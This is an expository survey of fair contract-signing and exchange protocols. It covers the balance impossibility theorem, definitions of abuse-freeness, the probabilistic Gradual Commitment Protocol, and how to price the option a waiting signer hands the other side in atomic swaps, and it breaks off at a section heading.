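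A designer can often work with bounds on the payoffs instead of exact figures. In *Rational Protocol Design*, Garay, Katz and colleagues (2013) treat security as a game in which a designer chooses a protocol and an attacker then chooses the best attack on it. All but one of their main results require only bounds on the attacker's payoff. In *How Fair is Your Protocol?*, Garay, Katz and colleagues (2015) use the attacker's payoff to compare protocols. A designer who cannot achieve fairness can then at least look for the protocol that gives an attacker the lowest payoff.

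## Balance, and why a signer who waits cannot have it

Every version of fairness so far concerns how an exchange ends, but signers may also care who decides how it ends. While Bob waits for *x* in ASW, Alice can either complete the contract or cancel it, and both endings are fair. Chadha and colleagues proved that any fair, timely and optimistic protocol passes through such a state if one of the signers is patient.

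### The broker and the buyer

Suppose the stockbroker from the first section plays Alice's role in ASW and has promised to sell the buyer some shares for 5,000 euros. Once she has the buyer's promise, she can wait to see whether a customer will sell her the shares for 4,900 before she reveals *x*. If nobody does, she can still ask for an abort. The third party does not see the messages between the signers, so it cannot tell that the buyer has already answered.

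The buyer could prevent this by immediately taking both promises to the third party. But that may take time and money, and a broker who is merely slow will answer soon anyway, so he prefers to wait. Chadha and colleagues point out that the longer he is inclined to wait, the better the broker's chance of finding cheap shares.

### Four degrees of control

Chadha and colleagues define an advantage exactly by assigning each signer a number in every state of the exchange. This number measures the signer's power to obtain the other's signature.

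| Value | What the signer can do |
|---|---|
| 2 | obtain the other's signature whatever the other does |
| 1 | be sure of obtaining it only if the other does nothing more |
| 1/2 | possibly obtain it if the other does nothing more, but not for certain |
| 0 | obtain it only if the other takes a further step |

An abort strategy reaches a state in which the opponent's value is 0, and a resolve strategy reaches one in which the signer's own value is 2. A signer who has both strategies has an advantage. Each strategy must work whatever the opponent does, so Alice and Bob cannot both have an advantage in the same state. Otherwise, Alice's abort strategy would bring Bob's value to 0 while his resolve strategy brought it to 2. The values take into account steps that break the rules, because they measure what a signer could do, honestly or not.

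In ASW the values develop as follows:

| Latest message to arrive | Alice's value | Bob's value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's promise | 0 | 1 |
| Bob's promise | 2 | 1 |
| *x* | 2 | 2 |
| *y* | 2 | 2 |

Once Bob has Alice's promise, he can add his own and ask the third party to resolve, but his value is only 1 because Alice might abort first. If her abort request is already on its way, his value drops to 1/2, since the result depends on which request arrives first. When Alice receives Bob's promise, her value rises to 2, because she can now resolve and he has no right to abort.

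At that point Alice can complete the contract, but she has a strategy for aborting it only if Bob waits before turning to the third party. If he might turn to the third party at any moment, she has no such strategy, because he may already have asked to resolve by the time she asks for an abort.

### A model of patience

The model of Chadha and colleagues has no clock, so it cannot represent how long a signer waits. Instead, each signer has timers, and an honest signer contacts the third party only after a timer has run out. Ordinarily a timer may run out at any point. To model an optimistic signer, they let the opponent decide when that signer's timers run out. If Bob is optimistic, Alice can therefore keep him waiting for as long as her strategy requires.

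Letting Alice set Bob's timer, which nobody could do in practice, restricts the analysis to runs in which Bob waits for her message instead of calling the third party. It also makes him wait as long as Alice likes, though no real buyer would. If he would give up after an hour, her advantage lasts at most an hour. Chadha and colleagues describe her control as proportional to how far the protocol lets signers avoid the third party. This is a reasonable interpretation, but their theorem contains no durations and proves only that a state with an advantage exists.

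### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to protocols with a fixed number of messages and an honest third party. If such a protocol is fair, optimistic and timely, and one signer is optimistic, then the opponent has a strategy for reaching a state, other than the initial one, in which the opponent has an advantage. The opponent only needs to be able to quit, ignore its own timers and intercept messages; it does not need to forge or recombine anything. More powerful opponents could do the same, so the theorem holds for them too.

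Suppose that Bob is the optimistic signer and Alice the opponent. The proof has four steps, and ASW provides an example of each.

1. **Bob gives Alice her first control.** Because the protocol is optimistic, there is a run in which the signers finish without the third party. Alice's value is 0 at the start of this run and 2 at the end, so some step first raises it above 0. That step must be Bob's. A value of 0 means that she can get nothing unless he acts, so nothing that she or the third party does can raise it. In ASW the step is Bob's promise.
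2. **Alice could already abort.** Consider the state just before this step. Timeliness requires that Alice be able to end the exchange if Bob falls silent, either by getting a contract or by making sure that he cannot get one. With a value of 0 she cannot get a contract from a silent Bob, so she must be able to prevent him from getting one. In ASW she can send the third party an abort request.
3. **She can still abort afterwards.** Bob's step sends something to Alice but nothing to the third party, because none of his timers has run out. The third party is in the same position as before, and Alice can behave as if his message had never arrived. If he sends more messages, she can ignore those too. He will not contact the third party himself, because she decides when his timers run out. A plan that worked against a silent Bob therefore works against an optimistic one.
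4. **She can also complete the contract.** Bob is still following the rules and waiting for her. If she goes on with the exchange, he will answer, and she will end up with his signature.

After Bob's step, Alice has both an abort strategy and a resolve strategy, which is an advantage. Her value need not be 2 yet, since she can rely on Bob's cooperation to complete the contract.

The theorem establishes more than the obvious point that anyone who waits for an answer leaves the decision to the other side. That point holds even before the exchange begins, when Alice can either take part or stay away, so the theorem excludes the initial state. Bob is worse off in the later state that the proof identifies, because he has already given Alice something that she may be able to turn into a contract without his further help, and she can still make sure that he gets nothing in return.

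### Why it does not help to go first or second

The theorem holds whichever signer is optimistic, and the GJM protocol is an example. Alice begins by sending Bob her private contract signature, which is a promise to sign. If she then waits, Bob has an advantage, because he can either have the third party convert her promise or walk away. He loses this advantage when he sends his own promise, since Alice can then obtain a contract from the third party. If Bob then waits, Alice has an advantage, because she can still abort. She loses it when she sends her actual signature, and from then on neither signer has an advantage.

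Chadha and colleagues point out that Alice, who moved first, can control the outcome if Bob waits. This holds even though Bob is the first to receive anything that he could turn into a contract. A signer who plans to wait cannot avoid the problem by choosing the other role.

The proof depends on timeliness, as the Boyd-Foo protocol illustrates. In the version that Chadha and colleagues analyse, Alice sends a signature that only the third party can convert into an ordinary one, Bob sends his ordinary signature, and Alice then sends hers. Only Bob can ask the third party for help, and nobody can abort. After the first message, Bob can complete the contract or stay silent, and Alice can do nothing about it even if she is impatient. But she never gains an advantage over him, because as soon as she has his signature, he can get hers from the third party. The protocol is not timely for Alice, so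 she has no abort strategy and the second step of the proof fails for her. The protocol removes one of the two advantages only by leaving Alice stuck if Bob goes silent.

Giving up optimism does not automatically help either. Suppose a third party handles every contract and has received Alice's signature but not Bob's. Bob can complete the contract by sending his signature or prevent it by withholding his signature. Allowing Alice to withdraw would make Bob less than certain of completing the contract only if she might actually withdraw while he was deciding.

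A signer may have no reason to use the power that an advantage gives her. Jamroga and colleagues note that the theorem involves strategies but not incentives. In the small signing games, for example, the payoffs are fixed and Alice always prefers a contract to no contract, so she would complete the exchange. The broker's advantage is useful to her because changes in the market can affect whether she wants the contract.

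### If the signer does not wait

Signers can avoid the situation in the theorem by turning to the third party sooner. ASW is balanced for such signers under certain assumptions about the network. Kähler and colleagues explain why, using a model in which events happen one at a time and either of two independent events may come first. Suppose Alice has just sent her promise. Bob can prevent the contract by doing nothing, but in this model he cannot be sure of completing it, because Alice's abort request may reach the third party before he does. He therefore has no resolve strategy. Similarly, Alice has no abort strategy after Bob sends his promise, because he may resolve first.

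*A Cryptographic Model for Branching Time Security Properties* (Cortier, Küsters and Warinschi, 2007) contains the first proof that ASW is balanced in a model with real cryptography, where an attacker could forge signatures with tiny probability. The model makes the timing assumptions explicit. A scheduler, separate from the attacker, decides when an honest signer stops waiting and when messages to and from the third party arrive. The attacker can read those messages but cannot delay, change or delete them.

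In the first half of the definition, the scheduler may help the attacker reach an unbalanced state. In the second half, the attacker claims to have reached one, and a new scheduler may do everything it can to stop the attacker, as long as it is fair. A fair scheduler does not end the run while anyone can still act. Without this restriction, the scheduler could stop the run before Alice contacted the third party, which would make it too easy for Bob to prevent the contract. It could also stop the run before Bob's own request went out, so he might be unable to complete a contract that he could complete in reality.

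This proof does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which assumes that Alice's opponent controls how long she waits before going to the third party. In the model of Cortier and colleagues, the new scheduler controls this, and it can send her there just when doing so hurts Bob most.

Balance in this sense is a modest guarantee, since it only means that Bob cannot be certain of getting whichever outcome he chooses. Suppose he has a faster connection and his request arrives first 95% of the time. After Alice's promise, he can always prevent the contract and can complete it with 95% probability. The state still counts as balanced, although few people in Alice's position would find that reassuring.

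### Requests that arrive together

Even the modest guarantee fails if Bob can ensure that his request arrives no later than Alice's. Kähler and colleagues show this in a model that proceeds in rounds. In each round, every participant reads the messages that have arrived and sends new ones, which arrive in the next round. The third party can therefore receive an abort request and a resolve request at the same time, so it needs a rule for this case.

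Suppose the third party handles resolve requests first. Alice sends her promise, which reaches Bob in the next round. Bob can ask to resolve in that round, which is also the earliest Alice can ask to abort. If both do so, their requests arrive together and Bob's takes priority. Bob therefore has an advantage, because he can either ensure that the contract is completed or prevent it by doing nothing.

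If the third party handles abort requests first, Alice has the advantage instead. Even if Bob asks to resolve immediately after sending his promise, her abort request can arrive in the same round and takes priority. She can also complete the contract, since she has both promises. The same argument works for GJM, because it has the same order of messages.

For GJM with priority for resolve requests, Kähler and colleagues identify exactly which states are unbalanced to Alice's disadvantage. These are the states in which Alice has sent her promise and done nothing since, Bob's promise is not on its way to her, and Bob has not asked the third party to resolve. If Bob's promise is on its way, Alice will answer it and can then obtain a contract from the third party, so Bob can no longer prevent one. If Bob has asked to resolve, he cannot prevent a contract either, because the third party will also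 give it to Alice. If Alice has already asked for an abort, Bob's request to resolve will come too late.

If the third party broke ties by tossing a coin, Bob could complete the contract with probability 1/2 and still prevent it with certainty. Kähler and colleagues consider this a serious imbalance as well.

The argument works because Bob can rely on not being late, so it holds even if a real third party rarely receives two requests at exactly the same moment. A reliably faster connection would give Bob an even stronger position.

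### A protocol that decides by degrees

In ASW, the order of the requests can decide whether there is a contract. In *Computationally Sound Analysis of a Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, Aizatulin, Schnoor and Wilke (2009) designed the Gradual Commitment Protocol (GCP), in which the order makes only a small difference. GCP stays nearly balanced even if Bob can delay Alice's messages to the third party for as long as he likes, provided they eventually arrive.

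The signers choose a number *n* and exchange commitments in *n* + 1 rounds. A commitment is a signed statement of the contract text and the round number. In each round, Alice sends hers first and Bob replies with his. The two commitments from the last round form the contract, so honest signers finish after 2*n* + 2 messages without the third party.

A signer who gives up waiting sends the third party a request with the latest commitment received from the other signer. The number of that commitment is the number of the request. If Alice has received nothing yet, she can send a request with the number 0. Each signer may ask only once, and the third party follows these rules:

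- It grants the first request, with number *i*, with probability *i*/*n*, and otherwise refuses it. Granting means issuing a replacement contract.
- If it granted the first signer's request, it also grants the second signer's.
- If it refused the first signer's request, it normally refuses the second signer's too. The exception is a request which proves that the first signer continued the exchange after asking. The third party then makes a new random choice, again granting the request with probability *i*/*n*.

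A request numbered 0 works as an abort request, because the third party never grants it if it comes first. The exception in the last rule resembles the one in Baum-Waidner and Waidner's multi-party protocol.

Suppose that Alice has just sent commitment number *i*, for some *i* up to *n*. If Bob wants the contract, he can ask for it at once and gets it with probability *i*/*n*. If he wants to prevent it, he can fall silent. Alice then has to ask with his latest commitment, whose number is *i* − 1, and she is refused with probability 1 − (*i* − 1)/*n*. With *n* = 4, Bob's chances are:

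| Alice's latest commitment | Bob can complete the contract | Bob can prevent it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/4 | 1 | 5/4 |
| second | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| third | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |
| fourth | 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| fifth | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Delaying Alice's request does not improve these chances. Once she has made it, she sends Bob no further commitments, so he can never prove that she continued. The third party's answer to her therefore decides the outcome for both if it handles her request first, and its answer to Bob does so if it handles his first and he has sent nothing since. By controlling the order, Bob can only choose between a contract with probability *i*/*n* and one with probability (*i* − 1)/*n*. Alice has the same two options after Bob's *i*-th commitment, since she can make her request with either of his last two commitments.

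### What "balanced" means here

Aizatulin and colleagues measure imbalance from the two probabilities in the table. If a signer can prevent the contract with probability *a* and complete it with probability *r*, the imbalance is the amount by which *a* + *r* exceeds 1. It is 1 for an ordinary advantage, where both probabilities are 1, and 0 for a completed exchange, where each signer has a contract and can no longer prevent one. In ASW, a third party that tosses a coin when requests arrive together leaves an imbalance of 1/2.

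In GCP the imbalance is at most 1/*n*. Bob reaches this maximum after Alice's first commitment, when he can certainly prevent the contract and can complete it with probability 1/*n*. (The formal theorem rules out these two probabilities adding up to exactly 1 + 1/*n*, which must be a slip.) Aizatulin and colleagues prove the bound for a single exchange, first with idealised signatures and then with real ones that an attacker cannot feasibly forge. They also prove that the protocol is timely.

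The drawback is the number of messages. Reducing the imbalance to 1% takes 202 messages, compared with four in ASW, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 2,002. Rabin's beacon protocol needs almost exactly as many for a similar level of risk, but GCP needs no outside help if both signers are honest.

GCP also resembles the protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues, in which signers exchange statements that the contract is valid with a rising probability. But in GCP, if the third party refuses an honest Alice's request, she knows that it will never grant Bob's. In the older protocol, once Alice has sent her first message, she cannot stop Bob from later trying to have the contract enforced. According to Aizatulin and colleagues, that protocol is therefore neither timely nor balanced for her, and in some states Bob can be certain of either result.

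A third party that chose freely rather than at random would make GCP balanced in the ordinary sense, because neither signer could be certain what it would do. Aizatulin and colleagues consider this free choice a significant drawback, since a third party meant to be an impartial judge would be pursuing its own strategy. The signers would also be unable to calculate their chances, as they can when the choices are random.

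### How the results fit together

For ASW to be balanced, Jamroga and colleagues require that neither signer can drop or delay the other's messages to the third party. This condition is necessary, because if Bob could hold back Alice's abort request, he would be sure of completing the contract once he had her promise. But it is not sufficient, because balance also depends on whether the honest signer waits and whether requests can arrive together.

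| When the honest signer may contact the third party | The order of requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| only when the opponent allows it | any | any fair, timely and optimistic protocol gives the opponent an advantage |
| at any time | neither signer can control it | ASW and GJM are balanced |
| at any time | requests can arrive together | ASW and GJM are unbalanced, and the third party's rule determines who benefits |
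| at any time | the opponent can delay the other signer's requests | ASW and GJM are unbalanced, and GCP has an imbalance of at most 1/*n* |

Jamroga and colleagues' condition excludes the last row but not the first or third. The positive results all concern signers who might contact the third party at any moment. Cortier and colleagues' proof belongs in the second row, as does an earlier proof for GJM by Chadha, Kanovich and Scedrov.

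GCP does not protect a patient signer either. Suppose Alice has sent her first commitment and will answer every message from Bob for as long as he likes. He can complete the contract with certainty by continuing to the last round. He can also prevent it with certainty by not replying, because the only request she can then make is numbered 0. The two probabilities add up to 2, however large *n* is. The bound of 1/*n* holds only if Alice might go to the third party instead of answering him. GCP removes the need to trust the network's timing, but signers must still be willing to stop waiting.

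## Abuse-freeness and what can be proved to an outsider

An optimistic protocol cannot prevent a patient signer from giving the other signer an advantage, but it may prevent the other signer from proving that advantage to an outsider. Chadha and colleagues argue that this is the strongest protection a patient signer can get.

Suppose Alice starts an exchange by promising to buy Bob's house for 300,000 euros, and Charlie has offered 290,000. Instead of answering Alice, Bob shows her promise to Charlie and asks for more. If Charlie outbids her, Bob never replies to Alice, and she gets no contract. If Charlie refuses, Bob takes Alice's promise and his own to the third party and sells to Alice. Garay and colleagues designed GJM to prevent this kind of abuse, in which a signer uses the other's willingness to sign as leverage in another deal.

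Bob needs both parts of his advantage, the power to complete the contract with Alice and the power to prevent it. Charlie would have no reason to outbid Alice if Bob could not complete the contract with her, and Bob would have no house left to sell to Charlie if he could not prevent it.

### What Charlie can check

Garay and colleagues call a protocol abuse-free if no signer can ever prove to an outsider that he or she has the power to abort or complete the contract.

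In ASW, Alice's promise is an ordinary signature on the contract text and the names of everyone involved, so Charlie can tell that she has started this exchange with Bob. He can then check the protocol's rules to see what Bob can do with such a promise.

In GJM, Alice's promise is a private contract signature, which Bob could have forged, so Charlie learns nothing from it. Bob can get evidence that would convince Charlie, but only by giving up his power to prevent the contract. If he asks the third party to resolve, it converts Alice's promise into an ordinary signature, but from then on it will also give Alice a contract. If he waits for Alice to send her ordinary signature, he must first send her his own promise, which she can use to resolve. Similarly, Alice gets Bob's ordinary signature only after she has sent hers to him or to the third party. Garay and colleagues base their security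 proof on this argument.

How much Bob can prove also depends on when he and Charlie communicate. In an off-line attack, Bob sends Charlie a single message, while in an on-line attack the two can communicate throughout the exchange. Suppose Alice proves something to Bob by answering his random questions. A recording of the questions and answers would not convince Charlie, because Bob could have made up both. But if Charlie chooses the questions and Bob passes them on, the answers may convince him. According to Garay and colleagues, every earlier contract signing protocol was open to on-line attacks, and only one optimistic protocol resisted off-line ones. GJM resists both, because Bob can forge a private contract signature without asking Alice anything.

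Garay and colleagues also describe a stronger attack, which begins before Bob registers his public key. He and Charlie create the matching secret key together, so that each knows only part of it. Bob then can't forge a promise from Alice without Charlie's help, so Charlie knows that any promise from her that Bob shows him is genuine. To prevent this attack, everyone who registers a key must prove, without outside contact, that they know the secret key.

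None of this helps Alice if Charlie can watch her network connection. He may then see for himself that she is exchanging messages with Bob, whatever kind of signature she uses.

### An ambiguous definition

Kremer and Raskin found Garay and colleagues' original definition of abuse-freeness ambiguous and proposed a stronger one. Garay and colleagues do describe abuse in several ways. Their definition refers to a signer proving their power over the outcome. Their introduction describes a signer who is not committed convincing an outsider that the other signer is. Their security proof checks that neither signer gets publicly verifiable information about the other's signing before being bound too.

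These descriptions can conflict. Suppose that in GJM, Alice sends her promise, gets no reply and aborts. When Bob later asks the third party to resolve, it sends him the abort token, which contains Alice's abort request with her ordinary signature. Bob can then prove to anyone that Alice started an exchange with him, but he no longer has power over its outcome. This counts as abuse if he has to prove only that she took part, but not if he has to prove that he has this power.

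UT Austin gives a formula for abuse-freeness in ATL. It protects Bob against a dishonest Alice:

¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇(proveToC ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇contractB ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇(aborted ∧ ¬⟨⟨B_h⟩⟩◇contractA))

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇( … ) | Alice has no strategy to reach a state in which |
| proveToC | she can convince Charlie |
| ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇contractB | and she has a strategy to get Bob's signature |
| ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩◇(aborted ∧ … ) | and she has a strategy to get an abort token and reach a state in which |
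| ¬⟨⟨B_h⟩⟩◇contractA | honest Bob has no strategy to get her signature |

The slides paraphrase this as saying that Alice cannot prove to Charlie that she has both strategies. But in the formula, convincing Charlie and having the strategies are separate conditions, so Charlie need not know about the strategies.

The formula also does not specify what convinces Charlie. According to Kähler and colleagues, Kremer and Raskin require roughly that he can deduce from a message that Alice and Bob have started a run of the protocol. They decide separately for each protocol which states meet this requirement, and set a variable by hand to mark them. For ASW, one would naturally set it as soon as a signer has the other's promise, and for GJM only once a signer has something that Charlie can check. The program can then verify everything except the judgement about what is convincing, so an analyst who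 overlooks a piece of evidence will also miss the abuse that relies on it.

To apply the formula to the house sale in ASW, we must exchange the signers' roles and drop the abort token. Bob can't request the token, but he doesn't need it, since he can prevent the contract by staying silent. Alice's promise convinces Charlie that a run has started, so the state counts as abuse if Bob can be sure of resolving before she aborts.

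### What Charlie knows

Chadha and colleagues replace the variable set by hand with a definition of knowledge. Charlie knows a statement if it is true in every run that he cannot distinguish from the actual one with a feasible amount of computation. He has none of the participants' secret keys, and all his evidence comes from Bob. Bob has a provable advantage over Alice if

- he has an advantage over her, and
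- he can give Charlie information from the run so far that lets Charlie know she is taking part.

A protocol is abuse-free for Alice if Bob never reaches such a state.

In the house sale, Bob has an advantage in ASW if Alice is optimistic. Her promise exists only in runs where she takes part, so showing it to Charlie gives Bob a provable advantage. In GJM, Bob can forge her promise in a run where Alice stays away, and that run looks the same to Charlie, so he can't know that she is taking part.

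Under this definition, too, Charlie need not know that Bob has an advantage. Chadha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires less of Bob than one might expect, and that his proof may still work after the exchange ends. They accept this because a protocol that withstands an easier form of abuse protects Alice more.

### Why old evidence is a problem

Kähler and colleagues wanted Charlie to be convinced of Bob's power itself. But a message can never prove that Bob still has an advantage when he shows it, because he decides which messages to show and when. He can keep a message that would convince Charlie today and show it next week, when Alice may already have aborted.

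Taken literally, the original definition would make every fair protocol abuse-free against off-line attacks. Bob could always use his advantage to complete the contract, after which fairness prevents him from denying Alice hers. He would still have the same message to show, so it can't prove that he still has the advantage. Kähler and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, calling a protocol abusive if Bob can convince Charlie that he is or was in an unbalanced state and might still be in one.

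To decide whether to believe him, Charlie applies a test to the message. He can take the message apart, compute hashes, verify signatures and compare the results with things he already knows, such as public keys and the contract text. A test is convincing if it meets two conditions:

1. In at least one unbalanced state, Bob can produce a message that passes.
2. Whenever Bob can produce a message that passes, he is in an unbalanced state, or was in one earlier in the run and could already produce such a message then.

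The first condition ensures that Bob might still have an advantage when he passes the test, and the second that he cannot pass without ever having had one. The abort token in GJM shows why Charlie needs the first condition. An honest Alice aborts only after sending her promise, so her signed abort request may well prove that Bob once had an advantage. But Bob can obtain the token only after she has aborted, when the advantage is gone, so a test that looks for this token is not convincing.

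Charlie also needs some idea of what might have happened. Kähler and colleagues represent his assumptions with a separate model of the protocol, which may differ from what Alice and Bob actually do. In their analysis, he assumes that only one exchange is taking place and does not know in advance whether Alice started it or is responding.

Whether a protocol counts as abuse-free could depend on which tests Charlie may use. Kähler and colleagues consider single comparisons, finite combinations of comparisons, and infinite combinations. Their definition implies that a protocol which is abuse-free for a stronger kind of test is also abuse-free for a weaker kind, because a protocol is abusive if one convincing test exists, and allowing more tests makes it easier to find one. They state the implication the other way round, but this does not affect their results, because a finite combination is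 enough to show that ASW is abusive, and GJM is abuse-free even when infinite combinations are allowed.

### Why ASW fails

When the third party in ASW gives priority to resolve requests and Bob's messages travel at least as fast as Alice's, Bob has an advantage once Alice has opened the exchange with her promise. Charlie, the outsider, tests for this by verifying Alice's signature and checking that the signed message has the form of an opening promise, with Alice's key first, then Bob's key, the third party's key and the contract text.

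Kähler and colleagues prove that this test is convincing. Nobody can produce Alice's signature without her secret key, so a message that passes must contain a promise she sent. As soon as she sent it, Bob had an advantage and could pass the test.

Checking the signature alone would not be enough. If Alice were the responder, her promise would also carry a valid signature, but it would not give Bob an advantage under this rule, because she could ask the third party to resolve immediately and her request would take priority over his abort request.

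If abort requests take priority, the signer who starts the exchange has the advantage, so Charlie has to look for the responder's promise instead. ASW is therefore abusive under either rule, although the rule determines whose promise counts as evidence.

The table applies the three definitions to the house sale in ASW, when Bob has Alice's promise and has not yet replied.

| Definition | What Charlie must learn | Is it abuse? |
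|---|---|---|
| Kremer and Raskin | a run between Alice and Bob has started | yes, if Bob can be sure of resolving before Alice aborts |
| Chadha and colleagues | Alice is taking part | yes, if Alice is optimistic |
| Kähler and colleagues | Bob has or had an advantage and may still have it | yes, if resolve requests take priority and Bob's arrives no later than Alice's abort request |

Bob shows Charlie the same signature in every row, and the definitions differ mainly in how they measure Bob's power. A balanced protocol is always abuse-free, because neither signer has an advantage to prove. ASW is balanced, and therefore abuse-free, if Alice might abort at any time and neither signer controls the order of requests. But Bob can still show Alice's promise to Charlie, who may not care that Bob is very likely rather than certain to complete the sale.

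### Why GJM passes

GJM is just as unbalanced as ASW in the model of Kähler and colleagues, but they prove that no test can convince Charlie. While Bob has an advantage, the only thing from Alice that he can show Charlie is her private contract signature.

Suppose a message that Bob builds from this signature passes some test. He can replace the signature with a forgery wherever it occurs. Charlie can't tell the forgery from the signature by any calculation, so the new message passes the same test. But Bob could have made the new message before Alice did anything, when he had never had an advantage. The test therefore violates the second condition and is not convincing.

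The proof must also cover the token that the third party signs when it aborts an exchange. Bob can get this token without Alice by pretending that he started an exchange with her and asking the third party to abort it. Charlie can verify the token, but it proves nothing about Alice, so replacing her signature with a forgery works in this case too.

The result doesn't depend on whether the third party's conversions look different from a signer's own. Kähler and colleagues give the full proof for a third party that handles resolve requests first and say the other case is analogous. Their model idealises the cryptography and covers a single exchange with an honest third party. They leave open whether a program can always decide if a protocol is abuse-free by their definition.

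### What a careless third party can reveal

The private contract signature hides Alice's participation only from people who lack certain keys. Chadha and colleagues point out in their study of multi-party protocols that Alice, Bob and the third party can all tell a genuine private contract signature from a forged one. If the third party confirms to Charlie that Alice's promise is genuine, Bob can prove to Charlie that she is participating. This cannot happen in the proof by Kähler and colleagues, because there Charlie can never obtain the third party's secret key and does not talk to the third party.

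A negligent third party can also give a signer better evidence than a promise. In the case Mitchell describes, it passes Bob's ordinary signature to Alice after she has aborted. She can then either enforce the contract or produce her abort token and pretend there is no contract, while Bob has only an abort token. She can also show his signature to Charlie, who can verify it.

Even an honest third party may reveal too much by following its instructions. In the three-signer protocol, the list in the third party's reply proved that the third signer was taking part. An analysis of abuse-freeness therefore has to include everything the third party signs, as well as the signers' own messages.

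### Would the abuse pay?

The definitions describe what Charlie can learn, but not what he does with it. Garay et al. and Chadha et al. use examples to explain the motive for abuse, and none of the three formal definitions assigns a payoff to Bob or Charlie. Any account of when rational people would abuse a promise is therefore an inference from the house sale and not a published result.

Charlie must have a reason to care about the evidence. Suppose the house is worth 320,000 euros to him, and he would have to offer 305,000 to be sure of beating Alice. If he raises his offer to that amount, he gains 15,000. If he stays at 290,000, he gains 30,000 when Bob has no other buyer and nothing when Bob can still sell to Alice. If the probability that Bob can still sell to Alice is *p*, staying is worth 30,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, so Charlie should raise his offer only if *p* is above 1/2.

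An ASW promise proves that Alice made an offer, but she may have aborted since. If Charlie thinks there is a 3/4 chance that she has not aborted, staying is worth only 7,500 and he raises his offer. If the promise is old and he puts the chance at 1/4, staying is worth 22,500 and he does not raise it. This supports Kähler and colleagues' decision to count evidence that shows only that Bob *might* still have an advantage. But their definition treats every such possibility the same, however likely it is, while Charlie's decision depends on the probability.

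In GJM, Bob can easily forge Alice's promise, so seeing it should not change Charlie's estimate of how likely Bob is to have another buyer. This protects Alice if that estimate was low to begin with. If Charlie already thought Bob probably had another buyer, he raises his offer anyway, and the protocol makes no difference.

Bob must also gain from showing the promise. If Charlie raises his offer to 305,000, Bob gets 5,000 more than Alice would have paid. But Bob has also told Charlie the exact price to beat. If Charlie would otherwise have guessed that the other buyer was offering 310,000 and bid 315,000, Bob has lost 10,000 by proving his claim.

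The evidence may even deter Charlie. It shows him that Bob can sell the house to Alice, and may still be able to after Charlie has signed. Bob cannot remove this doubt in ASW, because a responder has no right to abort. If Charlie is cautious, he might insist that Alice confirm she has withdrawn, and she would then find out what Bob was doing.

Finally, Charlie may believe Bob without any proof if Bob's behaviour makes sense only when Bob is telling the truth. Suppose Charlie's offer of 290,000 expires tonight, and there is an even chance that he will buy a different house before morning. If he does not, Charlie will return and offer 305,000 if he believes Bob. Without Alice, the best price Bob could get elsewhere is 270,000.

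| | Bob accepts tonight | Bob refuses (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Bob has Alice's promise | 290,000 | 302,500 |
| Bob has no other buyer | 290,000 | 287,500 |

Bob does better by refusing only if he has Alice's promise. If Bob refuses and Charlie returns in the morning, Charlie can therefore conclude that the promise is real, and it is rational for him to offer 305,000. Bob has used Alice's promise as leverage without showing it to anyone, and he can do this as easily under GJM as under ASW. The inference works only if Charlie knows Bob's alternatives and might not come back. If Charlie were certain to return, Bob would refuse even without another buyer, so Charlie could not infer anything from the refusal.

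## Premiums, deposits and third parties that can be bribed

An advantage can be worth money even if nobody can prove it to Charlie. Suppose the stockbroker has promised to sell 100 shares at 50 euros each. She holds the buyer's promise and can wait a day before she decides. By then the price will be 47 or 53 euros, with equal chance. If it is 47, she buys the shares for 4,700 euros, completes the contract for 5,000 and gains 300. If it is 53, she asks the third party to abort and gains nothing. Her average gain is 150 euros, or 3% of the contract's value. If she were bound from the start, she would lose 300 euros at the higher price, so her average gain would be 0.

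The broker's gain comes from the buyer, who overpays by 300 when the price falls and has no contract when it rises. The broker holds what finance calls an option, which is the right but not the obligation to trade at a fixed price until a fixed date. Option sellers charge a fee called a premium. A fair premium here would be 150, but a patient buyer in ASW gives the broker the option for free.

It also matters when the broker pays. If she pays 150 at the start and never gets it back, both sides average 0. If she pays only when she aborts, which is half the time, 150 is too little, because she gains 300 at the lower price and loses 150 at the higher one, for an average gain of 75. The premium would have to be 300 for her to gain nothing by aborting.

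### What the option is worth in a swap

Researchers have measured this kind of option in atomic swaps, in which two people exchange coins recorded on different blockchains. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out by fixed rules. As in ASW, the usual swap depends on revealing a secret number whose hash is already known:

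1. Alice picks a secret *s* and locks her coins in a contract on the first blockchain. The contract pays them to Bob if he submits *s* within, say, 48 hours, and otherwise returns them to her.
2. Bob locks his coins in a contract on the second blockchain. It uses the same hash, h(*s*), but has a limit of 24 hours.
3. Alice submits *s* to Bob's contract and takes his coins.
4. This makes *s* public, so Bob submits it to Alice's contract and takes hers.

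The time limits replace the abort request. After the second step, Alice can watch the market for up to 24 hours before she decides. *Atomic Swaptions* (2018) already describes this as an option for Alice and assumes that a short time limit can make the option's value negligible.

Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, estimated the option's value from a year of market prices. They used the Cox-Ross-Rubinstein model, which in effect repeats the broker's calculation many times. It divides the period into short steps, lets the price rise or fall by a fixed factor at each step, and works backwards from the deadline. A one-day option was worth about 1% to 2.3% of the coins for pairs of cryptocurrencies, and about 0.3% for stock indices and national currencies, which fluctuate less. *Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) likewise gives 2% as a premium that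 is often appropriate in practice.

In the model, the typical price move grows with the square root of the time available, so cutting a short deadline to a quarter of its length only about halves the option's value.

Han and colleagues propose two rules for charging the premium. If the parties want an option, Alice pays whether or not she completes the swap. If they want a plain exchange, she pays only if she lets it fail after Bob has locked his coins. The broker's example suggests that under the second rule, a premium equal to the option's market value would not fully compensate Bob.

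*Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) mentions another approach, by Robinson, which splits a swap into a sequence of very small ones so that little is at stake in each. This works for coins but not for the sale of a house.

### When either side can walk away

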